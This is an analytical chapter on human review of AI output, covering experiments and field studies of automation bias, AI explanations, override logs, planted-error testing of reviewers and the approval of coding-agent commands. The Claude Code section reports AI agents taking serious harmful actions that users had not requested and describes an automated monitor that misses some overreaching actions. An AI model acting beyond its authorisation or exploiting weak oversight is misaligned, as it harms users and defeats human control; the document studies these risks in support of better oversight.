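Handler 17 accepted the 420 pounds without opening the receipt, and no record can establish why. Experimenters can study the conditions that produce such decisions, although they cannot explain one handler's decision either. They plant an error in a file, give the file to hundreds of people, change one feature of the form for half of them and count how many people in each half miss the error.

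### The cost of correcting an error

The most useful experiment for designing a gate's form is the one with 2,784 participants that Bengio and colleagues cite. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked online workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each screen showed a table from a report, the rules for reading it and a figure, which participants marked correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on such tables, so they knew the right answer for each one.

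The researchers varied three things, which made eight groups. Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, and the others only had to click. The first three figures were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the rest. Half could win a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate tenth. Everyone saw ten tables, but the researchers scored only the last seven, four with a wrong figure and three with a correct one.

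Participants who had to supply a correction marked fewer figures as incorrect, accepting more of both the wrong figures and the right ones. Their overall accuracy was 68 percent, against 66 percent for those who did not have to supply one. Accuracy was the same in both groups after adjustment for age, sex, attitudes to AI and other differences. The paper's abstract mentions only the extra wrong figures that people accepted, which makes the requirement look more harmful than it was.

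Let *u* be the rise in the share of wrong figures that people accepted, and *o* the fall in the share of right figures that they rejected. With four wrong figures and three right ones, accuracy changes by (3*o* − 4*u*)/7. For accuracy to rise by 2 points, *o* must be at least 4.7 points, and larger if *u* is more than zero. The requirement therefore prevented needless corrections at a higher rate than it caused missed errors.

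An insurer that makes handlers enter a new amount for every override should expect a similar effect, with handlers challenging the AI system less often, both when it is wrong and when it is right. Whether that is worse overall depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Needlessly changing a payment from 420 to 500 pounds costs the insurer 80 pounds, and an auditor may find the mistake, while a missed error of the same size costs the traveller 80 pounds and may never be noticed by them. In a hospital, missing a tumour is far worse than taking an unnecessary second look.

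Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether the AI's output is right and another correct the outputs the first group flags. At the insurer, a handler who saw the week-old receipt would reject the 420 pounds and name the defect, and a colleague would work out the new amount. Challenging the AI would then take the first handler little more effort than agreeing with it. The researchers did not test this arrangement, and the insurer would have to pay for the colleague's time.

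The kind of error mattered much more than the form. Participants caught 82 percent of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77 percent of numbers taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. One figure was right but looked wrong to anyone who did not know a technical distinction, and only 21 percent of participants judged it correctly. The two lowest results come from very few tables, but they suggest that a handler with the receipt on screen is more likely to notice a wrong date than a misapplied policy clause.

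Some record formats store response times as a possible sign of rubber-stamping. In the experiment, participants spent an average of 55 seconds on both the screens they judged correctly and those they got wrong, although in the statistical model, people who took longer over the whole task did somewhat better. An insurer can reasonably ask about a two-second approval, but it cannot assume that a decision was right because it took a minute.

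Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three figures made a clear difference. Attitudes to AI did make a difference among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier. Those with less favourable views of AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptical people may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that make them better checkers.

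### Accountability and the duty to give reasons

The results on typed corrections suggest that asking for a reason only after an override would also favour acceptance. The effect may differ, though, because participants could copy the right emissions figure from the table in front of them, whereas a handler who has to justify an override must look for evidence and may think harder as a result. Beck and colleagues varied only the correction. They leave to future research whether loan officers would behave the same way if rejecting an AI's recommendation required extra documentation and justification.

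An older experiment seems to show the opposite. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that people using an automated aid in a simulated flight task showed less automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. If accountability makes people more careful, asking them for reasons should help.

The two results are compatible, because the participants in the flight task were accountable for all their decisions, including decisions to follow the aid. A short entry after every outcome would come closer to that kind of accountability than a form for overrides alone, and so would a supervisor who asks about a random sample of acceptances as well as overrides. It also matters what people are accountable for, since a manager who praises handlers for the number of claims they close each day holds them accountable for speed.

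An insurer could test how requiring claims handlers to give reasons affects the number of errors they miss. It would randomly assign each claim to a form that never asks for a reason, one that asks only after an override, or one that asks after every outcome. It would then plant known errors and intercept those claims before payment. Suppose handlers normally miss 20 percent of planted errors and the insurer wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 30 percent. It would need about 290 planted errors for each form, by the usual formula. Twenty handlers who each receive one planted error a day would supply all 870 in about nine weeks. The test would take longer if some handlers are much more careful than others, because decisions by the same person tend to be alike.

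### How trained people respond to wrong advice

Trained professionals such as claims handlers may resist bad advice better than online workers do. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists and most with more than 15 years of experience. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with a working AI system's estimate on the screen. The system was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

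Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25 percent tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 AI-supported assessments, the expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. Of those switches, 29 were from wrong to right and 38 were from right to wrong.

The AI nevertheless improved the estimates overall. Without time pressure, the average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7. But an estimate can move closer to the truth and still end up on the wrong side of the cutoff. For example, if the true figure is 24 percent, the expert first says 10, the AI says 30 and the expert then settles on 26, the error shrinks from 14 points to 2, but the sample now wrongly appears suitable for a test. Anyone evaluating a gate therefore has to choose a measure that fits the decision's purpose.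 For the insurer, wrongly deciding that the policy does not cover suitcases is a more serious error than being 10 pounds out on the deduction for wear.

The 38 harmful switches, about 7 percent of assessments, may overstate the AI's influence. People who estimate the same image twice often give different answers, and no group in the experiment made both estimates without AI, so some of these switches might have happened anyway.

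Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. Experts made 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without. The countdown also made experts rely more on the AI. The researchers modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's first answer and the AI's, and the weight on the AI was 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Experts also felt more confident with AI support, and those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a handler's statement that they were "very confident" would be weak evidence of an independent check.

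Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent.

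Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for several differences between the groups, the researchers estimate that 18.2 percent of the public and 8.3 percent of the cadets would follow the advice. Military training may not explain the gap. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets had also answered 77 percent of the practice rounds correctly, compared with 52 percent for the public, which is barely better than guessing. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores but could not rule out every difference between the groups.

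The cadets switched more often when they learned that the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5 percent of trials) than when testing was still under way (4.6 percent). The public switched about equally often in both cases. An insurer could tell its handlers how often claims model 3.2 had been wrong on similar claims, though it would probably need to train them to use the figure.

Both groups were much more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice. The cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials, and the public in 45.1 percent. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, but concede that some participants may have been sure of their first answer. The cadets were less likely than the public to follow wrong advice, but they were not more willing to accept correct advice.

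### Explanations and useful overrides

Designers often add an explanation to help reviewers tell good advice from bad. The explanation should matter most when the reviewer knows something the AI does not, such as what a claimant said on the phone. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) created this situation in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, where 752 online participants acted as hiring managers.

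Participants predicted whether an employer should hire each of 40 candidates. For the first 20, they and the AI saw the same ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, the most important of the three in this artificial task, and the researchers explicitly told them that the AI did not have it. Participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, then gave a final answer, and they earned money for being correct at either stage. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a brief version of the AI's reasoning, and a third saw the recommendation with an extensive version.

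Participants who had the extra rating agreed with the AI in 77.3 percent of cases when they saw no reasoning, 81.3 percent when they saw brief reasoning and 81.7 percent when they saw extensive reasoning. The rating, which the AI did not have, improved accuracy in all three conditions, but it helped less when participants saw the AI's reasoning. The gain was 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning.

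These differences are modest and may partly have another cause. When everyone had the same information, the reasoning slightly improved accuracy because it led people to rely on an AI that was better than they were. The groups that saw reasoning therefore started with higher accuracy and had less room to improve. The finding most relevant to a gate is the higher agreement among people who knew that the AI lacked a crucial fact. Shortening the explanation did not help.

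In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 early-stage innovations in a real screening task. Some worked alone, some received an AI recommendation and some received the same recommendation with a written rationale. Evaluators with AI were 19 percent more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially recommendations to turn an idea down. The rationales increased compliance but did not improve decisions more than the recommendation alone did.

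The conference version reports that both AI groups did better than people working alone. In a later version, which Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with a rationale did not. The later version argues that the rationales "suppress productive overrides", in which a person correctly goes against a wrong recommendation, because people read the persuasive text instead of checking for themselves. The researchers judged decisions against those of an expert panel. That is a reasonable standard, but experts can be wrong about unconventional ideas, and nobody yet knows which of the innovations will succeed.

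The danger for the insurer is greatest when the AI proposes to refuse a claim and attaches a fluent letter explaining why, because the handler may judge the letter instead of the claim. If the refusal is wrong, nobody is likely to reopen the traveller's file unless the traveller complains.

Other results are less clear. Cohen, Kraus and colleagues first reported in 2026 that people caught 16.2 percent of an AI's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5 percent when it gave only a number for its confidence. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the researchers revised the paper in August, keeping both percentages but no longer finding statistically significant differences between the kinds of support (*p* = 0.055). They now conclude that no single kind works everywhere. In a *Nature Medicine* study described by DHInsights (2026), doctors and laypeople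 assessed images of skin lesions, and again explanations did more harm than good only in some situations.

Explanations can also increase overrides without making them more accurate. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment where an AI system read biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the prediction when the explanation highlighted words related to gender, such as "he" or "she", than when it highlighted words about the job. They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others. A higher override rate after a change to the explanation therefore doesn't show that review has improved.

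Some reviewers may avoid reading explanations of AI output. In a lending experiment reported in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants more often overrode the AI's most profitable recommendation when they learned that it penalised women or borrowers who were not white. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations. A gate that offers an explanation behind a link should therefore record whether the reviewer opened it, and an employer who pays reviewers by results should expect some of them not to.

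An explanation is most useful when the reader can check it. A handler who reads "Age taken as four years; no purchase date found" knows to check the age against the receipt, while "Normal wear for an item of this age" sounds reasonable but contains nothing the handler can check.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If seeing an AI's answer sways people towards it, the insurer could hide the answer until the handler has formed a view. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in a 2021 experiment on meal planning, along with other designs they called *cognitive forcing*. Depending on the design, participants had to decide for themselves first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask to see it. Taken together, the designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. Participants liked these designs less, and the designs helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

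A year later, Fogliato and colleagues got less encouraging results from 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Some of them were asked to record a provisional answer before seeing the tool's output. Those radiologists were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The extra step did not lengthen the task. Deciding first seems to have made the radiologists stick to their own answers without making them better at recognising good advice.

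The experiments on hiring, aircraft and tumour cells are consistent with this, because everyone in them answered alone before seeing the AI's answer. The cadets and the public often kept a wrong first answer, while some pathologists gave up a right one. In the hiring task, the AI's reasoning still increased agreement among people who had already answered. Answering first is therefore not a complete protection, but these experiments cannot show how much it helped, because none included a group that saw the AI's answer from the start.

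When reviewers decide first, the evidence they use also matters. Nour ITS (2026), in *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse*, reports on MIT research in which people made worse decisions when they mistook repeated evidence for an independent second opinion. Handler 17 took the suitcase's age from the AI system's summary. If the insurer had hidden the 420 pounds but left the summary on the screen, the handler would probably have made a similar deduction, and the match would have looked like confirmation. To get an independent opinion, the insurer has to show the original documents first and withhold both the summary and the amount.

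Paige Prostate, software that looks for signs of cancer in digital images of prostate biopsies, has this order built into its intended use. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in 2021. The pathologist first reviews the image alone and records cancer, no cancer or defer. The software points to the spot it rates most suspicious only after that, so that the pathologist can look again. In the study that supported the authorisation, 16 pathologists read 527 images with and without the software, and on average they detected cancer 7.3 percentage points more often with it. The study did not test showing the software's finding at the start, so it is not evidence that this order works better.

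Recording the reviewer's first answer is also useful even if doing so doesn't affect the final decision. Rosbach and colleagues could count 29 helpful and 38 harmful switches only because they knew the experts' first answers. A gate that stored only the final estimate would have recorded 67 agreements with the AI. If handler 17 had read the documents and entered a deduction of zero, then seen the AI's 80 pounds and accepted it, the record would contain the initial zero, the AI's figure and the acceptance. An investigator could ask why the handler had changed their mind, and the insurer could count how often handlers abandon a right answer after seeing the AI's output.

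Assessing a claim from scratch takes time, which is much of what the insurer hoped to save. The insurer could ask handlers for a first answer on only a random sample of claims, or on only the most doubtful part of each claim, such as the age of the suitcase. Handlers who find the step pointless may type whatever comes to mind, so the insurer should check whether first answers vary with the evidence.

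### Abstaining when an answer is on the screen

Most of these experiments did not let participants abstain. They had to mark an emissions figure correct or incorrect, decide whether to hire a candidate, call an aircraft friendly or hostile, or give a percentage. Participants who did not know the answer had to guess or follow the AI, and the researchers could not tell a guess from a judgement.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*. A total of 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always decline to respond. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With advice available, the share of declined answers fell from 44 percent to 3 percent, and the share of correct answers from 27 percent to 9 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made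 people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. Participants rarely declined, whether they had asked for the advice or merely seen it on the screen, and their confidence nearly doubled.

The fall in accuracy reflects the choice of questions, since an AI that was usually right would have raised it. The fall in abstention is more troubling for a gate, because handlers there always see the AI's candidate answer. The insurer therefore cannot take rare abstentions as evidence that handlers nearly always know enough to decide.

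Incentives helped here, unlike the bonus in the emissions experiment. When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, participants sought and followed the advice less. They also declined to answer more often, though still far less often than people without AI. The emissions bonus went only to the top tenth and carried no penalty, which may explain the difference. An insurer would not want to fine its handlers for mistakes, but it could avoid counting abstentions against them. It could also ask "Do you have enough evidence to decide?" before it displays the 420 pounds, although nobody tested that order in these experiments.

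Declining to answer a quiz question is also easier than abstaining at work. When participants declined a question, it disappeared, but a handler who abstains has to give a reason and pass the claim to a colleague, who may resent it.

### Blame for overruling the AI

A reviewer may also think about how a decision will look later. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, members of the public acted as jurors in an invented lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. Although the radiologist's error was the same in both versions of the case, they were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if an AI system had detected the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too.

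A complete decision record therefore creates a risk for the person it names. A radiologist who knows that the AI's finding stays on file might accept doubtful findings to be safe, leading to unnecessary scans and biopsies. The experiment measured jurors' opinions and did not test how radiologists behave, and real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. A specific reason recorded at the time, such as "shadow caused by a rib, unchanged since last year's scan", helps the reviewer explain the decision if it turns out to be wrong.

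### Short tasks and working reviewers

Beck and colleagues' participants checked ten tables for £1.95. They had no coworkers, no queue of further cases and no claimant who might complain. Boredom and fatigue could not build up as they do over months of similar claims, so typing corrections may be more of a burden in practice. But claims handlers know their policies, hear about their mistakes and can lose their jobs, which might make them more careful. The pathology experiment used real experts, but their estimates did not affect any patient.

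The most important difference may be how often the AI was wrong. In the emissions experiment, four of the seven scored figures contained an error, and in the experiments on abstaining the advice was always wrong. Researchers need many errors to get a result from a short task, but an insurer would not use a system that failed so often. If its AI is wrong on one claim in fifty, a handler who decides fifty claims a day will see about one error a day and 49 correct proposals.

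People become less watchful when automation is consistently accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors with such automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Reviewers checking a good AI system at a busy gate may therefore miss a larger share of errors than participants did in these experiments, and a better system could make each remaining error harder to catch.

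## Logs and field studies of working systems

Logs and field studies cover people who review AI output in their everyday work. Their main weakness is that usually nobody knows the right answer to each case, so researchers can count overrides but cannot tell which were justified. A software fault in one American county gave researchers a way to judge whether overrides were justified.

### A child-welfare hotline that displayed wrong scores

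Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. After each call, a worker decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave its workers a tool that uses records of the family's past contact with welfare, health and justice services to produce risk scores from 1 to 20. The tool estimates how likely each child is to be placed outside the home or to be the subject of another call, and displays the highest score. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in". The worker can still decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval.

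The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had calculated some scores from incorrect family histories. The fault gave hotline workers false scores about real children, which no experimenter could ethically do. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers saw. They studied 11,802 calls, leaving out those that the law required the county to investigate and those about families already under investigation.

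The study also depended on the county's stored record of each score shown to workers. Nobody could reproduce the fault afterwards, so rerunning the system would have produced the corrected scores and hidden that workers had seen different ones.

Workers did not investigate 34 percent of all the calls that the tool labelled mandatory and 43 percent of those it labelled wrongly, even though each of these overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The 34 percent includes the wrongly labelled calls, so the difference between rightly and wrongly labelled calls was slightly more than nine points.

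Workers did better when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher and around 30 percent of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since the county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families in this range. When the displayed score was too high, workers' decisions clearly differed from those for accurate scores only in the top range.

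Workers who ignored the tool would also have appeared to correct its wrong scores, so De-Arteaga and colleagues checked whether the tool had changed decisions. The county investigated about 45 percent of calls both before and after August 2016, but it chose different ones. Among calls whose scores met the threshold for the mandatory label when recalculated on corrected data, the share it investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent. The workers were using the scores, though they did not always follow them.

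The hotline workers could do this without knowing about the fault, because they had heard the caller and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct history. They also had experience of deciding without a score, and the tool gave them only a number, with no explanation that might have replaced their own reading of the file. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the extra information and the experience helped, but they could not test this, and they ask whether workers hired after the tool arrived would do as well. They are unsure whether an explanation would have helped, since it might have exposed the fault or discouraged workers from checking the records. The claims handler who opens the receipt is in a similar position to the hotline worker who opens the family's records.

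A "wrong" score here means a miscalculated one, not a wrong prediction about a child, because the recalculated score is only a better estimate by the same model. Many of the miscalculations were small. Some original and recalculated scores also differed because information changed after the call, for example when staff identified a different adult as the suspected perpetrator. The county learned whether a family needed services only if it investigated, so the study cannot show how many children the workers missed.

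### When overrides make results worse

The hotline workers overrode wrong scores more often than right ones, but that does not show that their overrides did more good than harm overall. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) measured the overall effect of overrides at a car parts retailer in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*. They found that merchants who could override a data-driven tool reduced profitability by 5.77 percent. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) report in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* that the merchants overrode 71.24 percent of the tool's recommendations.

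Overrides increased profits on products whose sales were still growing and reduced them on mature and declining products. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest that merchants can add more when the software has little sales history to use. By the same reasoning, a handler's judgement may be more useful on the insurer's first claims for a new kind of electric bicycle than on claims for suitcases, which it has handled thousands of times.

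The direction of a change can matter too. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies of people who adjusted sales forecasts by hand. The adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward adjustments, especially large ones, usually helped. An insurer could make the same comparison by reviewing overrides that raised the payment separately from those that lowered it.

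People also override recommendations for reasons other than accuracy. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a study of warehouses run by Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, where software recommended a box size for each order. The software did not account for goods that could fold or compress, so workers fitted some orders into smaller boxes than it recommended. They also chose larger boxes for some orders, possibly because these were easier to pack. A log that recorded only "different box" would not show whether a worker was correcting the software or saving effort.

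A single override can also spoil a plan that has several steps. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet model a person who follows the software's policy, π_alg, with weight θ and their old practice, π_base, the rest of the time:

π_eff = θπ_alg + (1 − θ)π_base

They prove that even rare departures can produce results far worse than either policy would alone. Suppose software lets a shop's stock run low on Monday because it plans a large order for Tuesday. If the manager accepts Monday's recommendation but cancels Tuesday's order, the shelves end up empty, which would not have happened under either the software's plan or the manager's old routine. A reviewer at such a gate needs to see the later steps a proposal relies on.

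These results fit a wider criticism of human review. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents, including material on the Allegheny tool. Green concludes that most research shows people cannot reliably do the checking these policies expect, so the policies make faulty algorithms look safe and let agencies and software companies shift the blame to front-line staff.

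The hotline study is evidence that reviewers add something, but it does not refute Green's claim about reliability, because the county still investigated 57 percent of the wrongly labelled calls. Green does not propose leaving decisions to algorithms. An agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, show evidence that the planned human review works, and obtain public approval before starting. For a gate, this means testing reviewers as well as software, ideally before any candidate becomes final.

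### Medication alerts and their override reasons

Hospitals have logged overrides of medication alerts for more than two decades. The software warns a doctor that a prescription may be unsafe, for example because the patient is allergic to the drug or takes another that interacts with it. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. In a 2006 review of the early research, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 percent of these alerts.

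Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts from outpatient care in a 2014 study. Prescribers overrode about half of them, and the researchers judged 53 percent of a sample of these overrides appropriate. Prescribers overrode allergy alerts and kidney function alerts at nearly the same rate (77.4 and 78.0 percent), but the researchers judged 92 percent of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12 percent of the kidney overrides. A hospital that looked only at override rates would not have known that it needed to reduce false allergy alerts and get prescribers to take kidney alerts more seriously.

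The logged reasons often explain little. Grizzle and colleagues (2007) analysed 291,890 overrides of drug interaction alerts at six US veterans' medical centres. The software required a reason for overriding the most serious alerts, yet 53 percent of the responses to these fell into the category "no reason provided". The researchers rated only 20 percent of the reasons as useful to a pharmacist checking the prescription. A compulsory field therefore does not ensure that people enter a reason. Some common responses did contain a fact that the pharmacist could check, such as that the patient was already taking both drugs.

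In a 2017 study cited by Mitchell and colleagues, Ancker and colleagues found that primary care clinicians became about 30 percent less likely to accept a clinical reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit. They were also less likely to accept reminders they had already seen for the same patient. An insurer whose software attaches five routine warnings to every claim should expect its handlers to pay less attention to a sixth about a forged receipt.

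Later systems use machine learning to send fewer alerts. Segal and colleagues (2019) tested one on a hospital ward in Israel, where it looked for prescriptions that were unusual for the patient. It produced alerts for 0.4 percent of medication orders, a much lower rate than a conventional system's. Clinicians considered 85 percent of the alerts valid, and 43 percent led to a change in the patient's orders. These figures cover only the alerts that appeared, so they don't measure how many dangerous prescriptions the software missed.

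### Approving an AI agent's requests

AI agents that write software produce the same problem faster. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users accepted 93 percent of these requests. Later that year, in August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97 percent.

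Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. A plan describes the whole task in terms the user cares about and appears once, before the work starts, while a permission request may concern one technical command among dozens. Users may therefore read plans more carefully, but plans may also contain more that is worth rejecting.

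Anthropic tested whether people were checking commands by having 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment. During each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command could not run, and the testers did not know what the study was measuring. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. Auto mode, in which another AI model checks each action instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands.

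Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. Neither blocked the remaining 110. Having these testers review the commands that auto mode allowed would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943, though more attentive people might have blocked more.

Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue probably contributed, but someone who has approved 50 harmless commands also has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Both are reasons to ask people for fewer approvals.

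Anthropic used these results to justify changing its own product, and the testers had none of their own code at risk. The company also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who chose each mode and for what work. An earlier version of the automated check missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

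Approval rates also leave out decisions that never reach the user, so the 97 percent covers only the requests that still appeared. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a request, and nearly all of these rules permitted almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions and that people grant more autonomy as they gain experience.

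Auto mode may make users safer, as Anthropic's test suggests, but the log should not describe the actions it allows as human approvals.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines failures including oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". At the insurer, a handler who decides 50 claims in an eight-hour day has an average of 9.6 minutes for each. If the AI system prepares 200 claims a day for the same handler, the average falls to 2.4 minutes. The insurer still has a gate, but even a conscientious handler may be unable to read a long loss report in that time.

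### Job applicants whose answers nobody reads

Heavy workloads can also lead reviewers to give some cases much less attention than others. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, discussed automated recruitment with over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most employers thought their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many were probably making some decisions by automation alone.

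Typically, a tool scored each applicant, and a hiring manager looked at the scores and selected people for the next stage. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of people near the bottom. Its *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who sees applicants' answers along with a green, amber or red mark for each applicant. Training requires the manager to review every score, but the manager reads the green applications carefully, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them.

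The same manager decides on every applicant using the same software, but reviews only some of them. A log of which answers the manager opened, and for how long, would show who got a review, whereas a log of final clicks would show only that a human made every decision. The employer could also compare override rates by colour. If the manager changed one in ten green recommendations but none of 2,000 red ones, the overall rate would hide the fact that nobody had questioned the tool's rejections.

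The ICO gathered its evidence from employers who volunteered to talk, not through an audit, so it cannot show how common the practice is. The regulator also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37 percent reported automating rejections entirely. Whether a quick human review satisfies the law is a separate question from whether it catches errors.

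Human involvement can improve recruitment when people do more than confirm a ranking. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed logs for 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters could search the candidate database on their own, or first look at a list of candidates recommended by an AI system and then search. Recruiters who only searched chose candidates more evenly by gender than the AI system did, and those who looked at the list first chose the most evenly.

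The recruiters decided when to use the list, often based on how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the AI system may not have caused all of the improvement. Gender balance is only one measure of a good choice. Jobindex does not know who got the jobs, and 71 percent of the people its recruiters contacted never replied.

### Two gates with the same override rate

Almost every study above reports how often people overrode or accepted something. That figure depends on the AI system as well as the reviewer. Let *e* be the share of candidates that are wrong, *h* the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong one, and *f* the chance that the reviewer overrides a correct one. Then

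override rate = *eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term covers justified overrides, and the second covers needless ones. The share of all candidates that are wrong and still get through is *e*(1 − *h*).

Suppose the insurer has offices in Leeds and Bristol, and each handles 10,000 claims a year. Leeds uses an older AI system that is wrong on 5 percent of claims, and its handlers catch 40 percent of the errors. Bristol uses a newer system that is wrong on 2 percent, and its handlers catch 98 percent of the errors. Handlers at both offices override 1 percent of correct proposals.

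| | Leeds | Bristol |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 500 | 200 |
| Justified overrides | 200 | 196 |
| Needless overrides | 95 | 98 |
| Override rate | 2.95% | 2.94% |
| Errors let through | 300 | 4 |
| Errors let through, as a share of all claims | 3% | 0.04% |

The override rates are almost identical, but the Leeds handlers miss 75 times as many errors as the Bristol handlers. Re-examining the overrides would not reveal this difference either, because 68 percent of them were justified in Leeds and 67 percent in Bristol. The 300 errors missed in Leeds are all among the claims the handlers accepted.

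A falling disagreement rate is just as ambiguous. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for it as a possible sign of fatigue, but the insurer would need other evidence to rule out the possibility that the proposals had improved.

### Finding the errors that reviewers accept

The most direct way to estimate *h* is to plant known errors among the real claims and count how many the handlers catch. Anthropic did this with its dangerous commands, and the fault in Allegheny County accidentally created a similar test. If the insurer plants 100 wrong proposals at each office, it should expect handlers to catch about 40 in Leeds and 98 in Bristol.

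The insurer can then estimate how many real errors the handlers missed. In Leeds, a second handler re-examines the 295 overrides and finds that 200 were justified. If those 200 are 40 percent of all the errors, there were 500, and the Leeds handlers missed 300. This estimate is rough, though still clearly different from Bristol's. With only 100 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 50 percent, so the handlers could have missed from about 200 to 450 errors.

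The planted errors must be about as hard to spot as the real ones. If the insurer plants obvious mistakes and the Leeds handlers catch 80 percent of them, the same calculation gives 50 missed errors instead of 300. As the experiment with emissions figures showed, people may catch most misread numbers and still miss most misapplied rules. The insurer should therefore copy errors found in past claims and report the catch rate for each type.

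Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that someone who misses one could be given a break, a different task or more training. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers may reuse the data to judge staff. A measure tends to become less reliable once people are rewarded for it. Handlers whose bonuses depend on catching planted errors may learn to recognise them and give the real claims less attention.

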